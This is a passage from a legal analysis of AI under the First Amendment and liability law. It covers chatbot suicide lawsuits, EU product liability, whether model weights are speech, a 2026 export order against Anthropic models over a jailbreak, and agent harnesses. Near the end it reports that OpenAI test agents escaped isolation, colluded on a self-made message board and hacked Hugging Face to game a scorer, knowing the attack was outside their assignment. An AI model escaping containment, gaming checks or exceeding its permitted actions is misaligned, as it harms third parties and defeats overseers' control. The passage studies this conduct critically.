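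Families would still have to show that the safeguard was feasible and would probably have prevented the death. Volokh describes this kind of argument as standard in lawsuits over defective designs, and accepts that it might also apply to false and damaging statements by AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, so judges would not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

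### The lawsuits against OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known lawsuit of this kind against the maker of ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam killed himself at 16. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note. They say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. They are suing for negligence and for strict liability over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings. They later alleged that the company had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before he died.

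OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides therefore have an argument about whether the harm was foreseeable. The flagged messages suggest that the company could have known he was in danger, while the referrals suggest that its safeguards partly worked. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI must pay, and Tone was still writing in August 2026 about what would follow if judges let such claims reach trial.

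The widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting has a harder case in one respect, because another person chose to kill her husband. Law360 reported that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the lawsuit in September 2026. She replied in October, and the judge doesn't appear to have ruled by early December.

The widow's case depends partly on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who hears a patient's plan to kill somebody may have to protect the intended victim. A Florida appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, so she can't easily rely on it even if the judge regards ChatGPT as an adviser. She has one advantage over a user who sues, because her husband never agreed to terms of use or saw a warning that ChatGPT might be wrong.

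Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thought the lawsuit would probably serve as a model for others. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical.

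The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when it should have known they weren't. They say it misled parents with an age rating of 12 or 13 and never kept a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. As examples of harm they cite help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse the company of using flattery to make people dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of AI agents, which is also the main issue in California's November lawsuit.

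Texas has also sued OpenAI under its consumer protection laws, alleging that the company's chatbot gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. None of the state cases appears to have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private lawsuits in San Francisco on the same day that the eight states sued. The group expects them to join a coordinated California proceeding that already includes many of its dozen earlier cases.

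The states' main claim largely avoids the problem in *Winter* because it targets OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT rather than ChatGPT's answers to users, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. But this approach works only against a company that made promises, so one that promised less could sell the same chatbot without facing this claim. The claims about flattery and dependence are more vulnerable to a free speech defence because they come closer to regulating the conversations themselves.

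### Software and information in Europe

A European case resembles the mushroom case. An Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen Zeitung*, printed a column recommending grated horseradish for pain. It told readers to leave the horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a woman who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the qualities of the printed paper.

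The court was applying a product liability law from 1985. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, and its recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain the law) name AI systems as an example. Under Recital 13, however, information isn't a product, so the rules shouldn't apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books and media files, or to the mere source code of software.

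So a chatbot is a product, but it isn't clear whether one of its answers is merely information. If a chatbot gave the horseradish advice, the company could cite the recital and compare the answer to a page in an e-book. The injured woman could reply that an e-book reader only displays text, whereas a chatbot's function is to produce answers, so dangerous answers are a defect in the software itself. Her argument seems better, since otherwise the directive would cover AI systems but exclude much of the harm that chatbots do. But judges use recitals to interpret a law, and the Court of Justice will probably have to settle the question.

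If she is right, Europeans will have a much easier claim than Americans. They will have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not carelessness. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. When a case is too technically complex for the injured person to prove, the judge can also presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, so it could apply to some of the harms that American families describe. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who loses money by following bad tax advice would have to sue under a different law.

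Companies can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove that defence in some cases. A court can also reduce the award if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning. The directive doesn't allow a reduction merely because a third person's act contributed to the damage. That could matter in a European case like the Florida shooting, but the victim's family would first have to prove that a chatbot is defective when it helps a murderer.

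## Are model weights and access to a model publications or equipment?

Lawsuits over a chatbot's answers come after somebody has been hurt. To act earlier, a government can stop a developer from releasing a model's weights or restrict who may use a model that runs on the developer's computers. The First Amendment's limits on these controls depend partly on whether sharing a model is more like publishing a book or shipping a machine.

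### A file nobody can read

In 2024, when the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export controls on some AI systems, digital rights groups and academics warned that controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, relying on the encryption cases, including *Bernstein*. Rozenshtein answered that those cases concerned source code, which programmers write partly for one another, whereas people neither write weights by hand nor read them. He printed the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little programming can follow the code, but even an expert can't say what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software, and a real model has billions of them.

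On this view, weights resemble object code, because they mainly tell a computer how to turn a prompt into an answer. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree about the weights, but think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train models, because engineers write, read and argue about them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, classify releasing weights as conduct, but allow that people may have a right to receive what a model generates. Someone could then have a right to read a chatbot's answers without having a right to obtain its weights.

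One reply is that weights are a kind of scientific data. Nobody can read the raw output of a seismograph either, but a ban on publishing earthquake measurements would look like censorship. Rozenshtein answers that measurements describe the world, whereas people use weights mainly to make a computer do something.

That is true of most people who download a model, but some researchers download one to study the weights themselves and find out how the model stores facts or why it misbehaves. Kerr's padlock is a problem for this argument because a locksmith may also want a padlock to study. How people actually use a file is a factor in Judge Krause's test in the gun file case, so the test offers a way to separate the cases. A small model that a university releases alongside a paper would probably do better under that test than a general chatbot that millions of people run at home.

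Another reply accepts that weights operate a machine but adds that the machine produces language. An article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. This seems to go too far, since a printing press is also made to produce language, and nobody considers the press itself speech. But people need presses to publish their speech. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this point, arguing that a government couldn't ban the sale of a video game just because no player reads its object code, and that a ban on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to use the model.

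Rozenshtein thought this would rarely matter, because most people use models such as ChatGPT and Claude through the developer's servers and don't need the weights. That was a good answer in 2024, but it depends on the servers staying available. In June 2026 the government showed that it could get a company to switch a model off, which nobody can do to weights that a person has already downloaded.

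Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. This is sensible, because a system with short deadlines and quick access to a judge could survive even if courts later decide that weights are speech. Without these protections, it would have the same defects as the encryption rules in *Bernstein*. However, officials might have to decide before they had finished testing a model, and explain to a judge, perhaps in secret, exactly what it could do.

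Mark and Scher also expect a licensing system for models to survive if it has proper procedures. They call it an "administrative prior restraint", whereas in a classic prior restraint the government simply forbids a publication. They would treat a rule making AI research secret as the classic kind, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A government could therefore find it easier to restrict a model than to suppress a paper on how to train a better one, although the paper might help a rival more.

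### The rule of January 2025

The United States has tried to control weights by regulation once. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of advanced models to the export control list and limited exports of AI chips to many countries. The rule didn't cover published weights, so a company would have needed permission to send secret weights to some foreign data centres but not to post them online. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares this to guarding a factory after posting the blueprints online.

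The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". No general control on weights has replaced it.

The exemption follows the usual treatment of public information in export law and reflects the limits of what a government can achieve. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so controls have to apply elsewhere. An American licence also doesn't bind a foreign developer. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, and *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptics rated the model highly.

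American policymakers then began to discuss keeping Chinese models out of the country, an idea that Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) attacked. An import ban would affect Americans more directly than an export rule does. If weights are speech, an American who wants to download Kimi K3 is in much the same position as Corliss Lamont, who wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, but if they are equipment, he is more like someone who wants to import a foreign car.

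### June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and block them.

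On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restriction applied to a bank in France, an Indian engineer in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

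Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

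Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that eight other models, some much weaker, could all produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw.

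If Anthropic's tests are right, switching off Fable barely hindered attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it tested, and the government hasn't published any tests of its own. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026), but he didn't describe the evaluation.

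Some critics suspected that the export order had a different motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" until a court suspended the label. The EFF, a digital rights group that represented Bernstein in the 1990s, calls the label unconstitutional retaliation and thinks the export order may have been too. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. The Amazon report is a more ordinary explanation, and no court has considered whether the order was retaliatory. But if the order punished Anthropic for its public stance, it would violate the First Amendment even if models are only equipment, just as a city can't take away a critic's parking permit because of what he wrote.

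### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The bureau can send one without seeking public comment. Kessler told the committee that the bureau also doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications.

The letter rested on two powers. One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

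The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and Canadians and Norwegians lost access too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

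Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the notice and consultation process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies, whether Anthropic's models could do anything that unrestricted models couldn't, and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted.

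On 26 June, Lutnick eased the controls, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on the list. Lutnick kept the controls on Fable 5, and according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time. For a few days, the government therefore allowed access to the version with fewer safeguards while blocking the version with more, which makes sense if the danger lay in who was using the model.

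Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so honest programmers got a less useful model to guard against something the company considered routine security work.

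Only one customer appears to have challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued in Washington, D.C., on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the lawsuit after Anthropic restored access, and no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

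### What had Anthropic exported?

An export licence is necessary only if somebody exports something, and it isn't obvious that Anthropic did. Suppose someone in Canada telephones an American engineer to ask about a machine tool. The engineer may need a licence to explain how to build a controlled part, or to send the part itself, but he doesn't need one just to answer the call. Lawyers have proposed a theory about Fable that corresponds to each of these three cases.

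| What the government controls | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mostly Anthropic's foreign employees who can get at them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who would get one | Most answers are harmless, and nobody knows in advance which ones won't be |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | The department had treated remote use of software as a service |

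Rozenshtein considers the weights the cleanest fit for a control because they are the technology itself, and anyone who holds them can run the model without Anthropic. But Fable's weights never leave the servers that run it, so controlling them would restrict only some of the company's staff. He warns that this could lock out the researchers who would have to fix the problem and eventually make it hard for American companies to hire foreign experts.

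The theory about answers comes closest to the danger the government described. The list of controlled items includes some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so Rozenshtein thinks a model's answers that help with such attacks arguably count as controlled technology. An answer clearly reaches the user, as the engineer's explanation reaches the Canadian.

However, Lutnick's letter named the models but no particular kind of answer, and Mayer Brown points out that it didn't identify a controlled item that the models help people make or use. An answer that only repeats published information would normally be exempt anyway. To justify blocking every answer, including translations and recipes, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block the dangerous ones, which the two sides disagreed about.

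This theory is also the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge. Requiring a licence for a chatbot's answers would restrict text that people read, which raises the unresolved question of whether chatbot output is speech. Foreigners abroad probably couldn't bring that challenge, but the Indian engineer in Ohio could.

Lutnick's letter restricted access to the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the customer didn't receive the source code or other technology. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on those opinions for years and that the opinions were still on the department's website in June. The department also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as receiving it. A Fable customer types a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the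 source code or the model's design.

The department could reply that a determined customer can extract much of a model through *distillation*, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review finds a weakness in this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the department's rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. Because distillation takes so many questions, it would also be a better reason to restrict heavy users than to cut off a French student asking for help with an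 essay.

Congress had been working on the same gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, and the bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote his letter. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. The bill doesn't prove that, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims. But together with the cloud opinions, it makes the access theory the least convincing reading of existing law.

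The Treasury Department can restrict services more easily. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so in principle it could restrict access to a model without proving that anyone exported an item. But the law behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", and Legion argued in its complaint that Fable and its answers qualify.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the exemption for software that a company has made widely available. But to claim that it had published Fable, Anthropic would have had to argue that letting people use a model amounts to distributing it, which is close to what the government needed to prove.

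An order aimed at particular answers would have been easier to defend. The government could have told Anthropic only to stop foreign users from getting certain kinds of help with cyberattacks. The two sides ended up near that result anyway, since Anthropic's change to the model was a filter on a certain kind of request.

### Voluntary testing

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get them early.

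OpenAI went further than testing on 26 June, when, at the government's request, it released its next model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It described this as a short-term step. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* promised the government early access to its most capable models and staff to help test them. It also proposed a scoring system that gives a jailbreak a low score for capability if weaker models can already do what it unlocks. Such a score could have narrowed the disagreement over Amazon's report.

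If companies are free to ignore the system, it isn't a prior restraint, just as a publisher isn't restrained when it chooses to ask a scientist to check a manuscript. But a House member asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

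The Supreme Court has ruled on a similar voluntary system. In the 1950s, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and a police officer visited to check. The state argued that the commission was only giving advice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court held that the system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because people don't lightly ignore officials who hint at prosecution.

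Kessler's remark is at least as clear a hint as the commission's letters, and he could point to an example. Anthropic was also less able to resist than a book distributor. Bove notes that the company relies heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, so investors would have worried that the government could switch off its products. Software vendors were in a similar position under the encryption controls of the 1990s.

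But *Bantam Books* was about books, and if a model is equipment, officials may generally press its maker to delay a release, as they might press a carmaker to delay a car with faulty brakes. The weights are probably closer to equipment. Access is harder to classify, because the customer receives only answers, and a delay keeps those answers from millions of readers. A court that recognised a right to receive them would still have to ask whether the officials were concerned about the content of the answers or about what people could do with them. With hacking, the government has a good argument that it is concerned about what people could do. A court might then treat the delay as a content-neutral restriction, and the *Freedman* safeguards wouldn't necessarily apply.

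Mark and Scher's defence of licensing doesn't help the government much, because they rely on procedures that protect the applicant and think Congress must pass a law to create the system. Officials issued the June order under an older law, without published criteria or a deadline. The framework that followed still wasn't public in mid-October, and Conner points out that this left it unclear which models it covers and even who has access to the document.

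Cooperating with the government may not protect a company either. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable before its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick sent his letter three days after the release.

Anthropic doesn't object to the government having the power to block a dangerous model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for that power, with protections against political favouritism, two days before the letter arrived. Vagle's advice would fit a law granting it. If the *Freedman* safeguards had applied in June, Lutnick could still have acted on a Friday evening, but within days he would have had to show a judge that the jailbreak gave attackers something they couldn't get from other models. OpenAI's delayed release would be harder to challenge in court,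 because the company agreed to the government's request and there was no order.

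## What changes when a model's output is carried out as an action?

The Commerce Department restricted Fable because attackers might use its answers to break into computers. A model connected to software that carries out its answers can also break into a computer without anybody reading them.

### From text to action

An agent's model still only writes text, and a surrounding program, often called a *harness*, carries out the actions. The harness gives the model a task, a list of tools (such as a web browser or an email account), and a format for using each one. When the model writes something in that format, the harness runs it as a command and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then writes its next step, and the process repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the harness stops it.

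Suppose a property manager asks a chatbot about an electronic lock, and it shows her a one-line command that opens the lock by exploiting a flaw. The command has no effect until she sends it to the lock, so she can first ask what it does, notice that it would open every door on the floor, or decide that she has no right to go in.

Now suppose the manager tells an agent to let a plumber into flat 12. The agent can't find the tenant's code, so the model writes the same command, and the harness sends it to the lock. The door opens before anyone has seen the command. The manager wanted the door open, but she never chose to exploit a flaw and might have preferred to phone the tenant.

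Most reasons for treating words leniently depend on someone reading them. The command sent to the lock doesn't inform or persuade anybody, no one freely decides whether to act on it, and nobody has time to object. Mistakes also matter more, because a command that would only be a bad answer on a screen may open the wrong flat when an agent sends it. And because the lock's response goes back to the model, the agent can keep trying variations long after a person would have given up.

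A company can bring a person back into the process by requiring approval before the harness takes risky steps. That works if the manager understands what she is approving. If she has already clicked "allow" fifty times that morning, she is more like the customers in *Vartuli*, who were meant to follow their software's trading signals without thinking.

### Saying and doing

Tone proposes that courts ask whether a lawsuit targets an AI's expression or its actions. If it targets actions, the First Amendment "may recede" and ordinary injury law can apply. Tone admits that this line runs "through the middle of a single system", and warns courts not to read the exception for actions so broadly that it defeats the rule for speech.

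A plaintiff can describe any answer as something the chatbot *did*, and a company can describe any command as text. One way to apply Tone's question is to ask whether the text could have caused the harm if nobody had understood it. The command to the lock could have, but the wrong answer about the mushroom caused harm only because the forager read and believed it.

Under this test, some text counts as action even when a person is involved. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a program to organize his photos, runs it without reading it, and loses them. He chose to run the program, but he made no judgment about the instructions that deleted his photos. His complaint is that a tool malfunctioned, so the Ninth Circuit's aside in *Winter* about software that fails to do its job would help him. The same program is still expression for a student who reads it, so judges would need to know how people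 used the code, as they already do under *Corley* and Judge Krause's test.

A design file is similar, since a printer doesn't need to understand it. But somebody still has to want the object and print it, so a state can target the file or the manufacture. In the California Attorney General's *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the state and the city of San Francisco target both. They accuse two organisations and three people of illegally distributing code for 3D-printing guns and of promoting and facilitating the illegal manufacture of guns. The distribution claim raises the unresolved question of whether gun files are speech. If an AI agent designed a gun part and sent it straight to a printer, the state could enforce its rules on making guns, and whether the file is speech would matter much less.

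An agent that persuades someone belongs on the speech side. Suppose the property manager's agent phones the caretaker and talks him into opening flat 12. Placing the call is an action, but the call works only because he understands it. Sending words does not by itself turn them into conduct, or every emailed newspaper would be conduct too. If the agent lied to him about a gas leak, the state could still punish the lie as fraud, but fraud normally requires someone who means to deceive, and the manager may not have known what her agent would say. A rule requiring automated callers to identify themselves as machines would avoid that problem.

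Political messages are harder because a person may not have chosen them. An article published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, gives the example of a man who tells an AI system to bring down every politician who wants to regulate AI. The system picks the targets, writes the attacks and posts thousands of them. The article proposes a test borrowed from the U.S. Copyright Office, based on how much a person contributed to a work and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. Under this test, the First Amendment would treat a journalist who uses AI to tighten her own article as the speaker, but not a campaign worker who releases a swarm of agents with one general goal. People who could show drafts or chat logs would get the benefit of the doubt.

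The test is a sensible way to decide whether the campaign worker is speaking, but it doesn't turn the posts into conduct, because they affect an election only if voters read them. Copyright is also an imperfect model for free speech. When the Copyright Office refuses to register a machine-made picture, everybody can still look at it, whereas a ban on machine-made political messages stops voters from seeing them. The article relies on the familiar objection that no human is speaking, and cites a court that refused to recognise a right to listen to captive monkeys. But voters can understand a political attack and might change their minds because of it, so politicians would be far more tempted to ban it.

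A state could limit how many accounts one person's agents may run, or forbid the agents to pose as local voters. Such rules would still burden speech, but they would depend much less on the content of the messages.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents got out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

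The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack.

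Many of the agents had received accidentally impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Tone describes the attack as a hunt for the answer key, but according to METR, it seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

The investigators had access to more than 1,000 unedited records of agents' work, but the records were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

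The case is useful to lawyers because the agents had no human audience. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the 70,000 messages, and no customer was waiting to read them. Even the broadest theory of free speech for AI, which is based on a reader's right to receive information, barely applies here. If 700 burglars had planned a break-in on a message board, prosecutors could have used their words against them under the principle in *Giboney*.

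### Who broke the law?

A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its central claim is that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. The group doesn't own the hacked computers, so it is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws.

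The difficulty is the word "knowingly". OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. LASST answers that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST also alleges that on 5 July OpenAI took offline an internal system that its agents had compromised, then resumed the tests two days later (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). If true, this shows that OpenAI knew its agents could misbehave, but not necessarily that it knew they would attack another company.

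LASST also cites a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law stops a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This prevents OpenAI from putting all the blame on its agents, but it doesn't prove what anyone at OpenAI knew.

Negligence seems a better fit, because OpenAI could be liable without knowing about the attack. Resuming the tests so soon after an earlier breach would be strong evidence of carelessness. The mushroom hunters lost because publishers needn't check their facts, a rule that has nothing to do with keeping dangerous software contained. Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but it hadn't sued when LASST filed its case. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributed this to "structural reasons". LASST's own injury is less direct, since it consists of staff time spent briefing regulators and the public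 about the hack.

Agency law makes employers answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, because American law traditionally treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. A victim therefore usually has to show that the user was at fault or that the product was defective, so a company could reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with software that does the same job. There is a good argument for closing that gap, at least where a company gives software the discretion it would give an employee. The employer rule could cover OpenAI's agents even if OpenAI argued that they went far outside their assignment, because employers often have to pay when an employee uses forbidden methods to complete an assigned task, which is roughly what these agents did.

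California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, misled the public about its precautions, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

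The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, the law traditionally used against people who block roads or foul rivers. It can do this without Hugging Face's help and without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended a hack. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioids in 2021, but a California appeals court applied it to lead paint in 2017, so California may be a favourable state for the suit.

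### The missing speech defence

OpenAI doesn't appear to have claimed that the First Amendment protects what its agents did. It called LASST's lawsuit "completely without merit". It told Boone that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and listed the safety measures it had taken since the attack. Both cases are at an early stage, so OpenAI could still raise a free speech defence. Free speech is already an issue in the Florida State University case, which concerns text that ChatGPT showed to the attacker.

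OpenAI would have a better speech argument against some of the remedies. On 28 September Florida asked a judge to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. Such an order could restrict research before anyone does it, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training. LASST wants an order against knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from researching or publishing.

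### Regulating the ability or the connection

Some regulators will want one rule for text and action because both depend on the same ability. A model that can open a lock as an agent can usually explain how to open it, and a competent programmer can write a simple harness that lets a model act in an afternoon. A law that covered only companies selling agents would not cover an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and connects it to tools at home. A single test of what a model can do would also give regulators evidence about both dangers.

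The break-in adds to this argument, because a rule about connections depends on somebody controlling them. OpenAI had connected its agents to an internal service for installing software, and the agents repurposed it to communicate. Limiting the official list of tools doesn't help much if a capable model can find others.

The main argument for regulating the connection between a model and the systems it can act on is that this doesn't restrict people who only read its output. A rule against models that can find software flaws would also hurt the programmers who use them to fix those flaws. A rule about connections could require companies to limit what agents can reach, log what they do, get approval for certain steps and be able to shut them down quickly. An inspector could check all of this without judging any ideas, and companies already make most of these decisions. California's complaint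 takes this approach, focusing on how OpenAI tested, contained and monitored its models.

The two approaches can work together if a model's ability determines how strict the controls on its connections must be. Biologists already work this way, handling more dangerous organisms in more secure laboratories. An agent that can only book meeting rooms would need few precautions, while one that can break into other companies' computers would need much stronger isolation than OpenAI's had. Both could still answer questions. However, this approach would not stop a person from reading a model's instructions and carrying them out by hand.

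## How much do model outputs add to the ability to do physical harm?

Someone who follows a model's instructions by hand may still fail, or might have succeeded without the model. *Marginal uplift*, the model's own contribution, is a person's chance of success with the model minus their chance with the best alternative source of help, such as a search engine, a textbook or an older model. It also matters in court, because a state that has to justify a ban on certain answers must show that the ban would prevent some harm.

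### A small uplift and a large one

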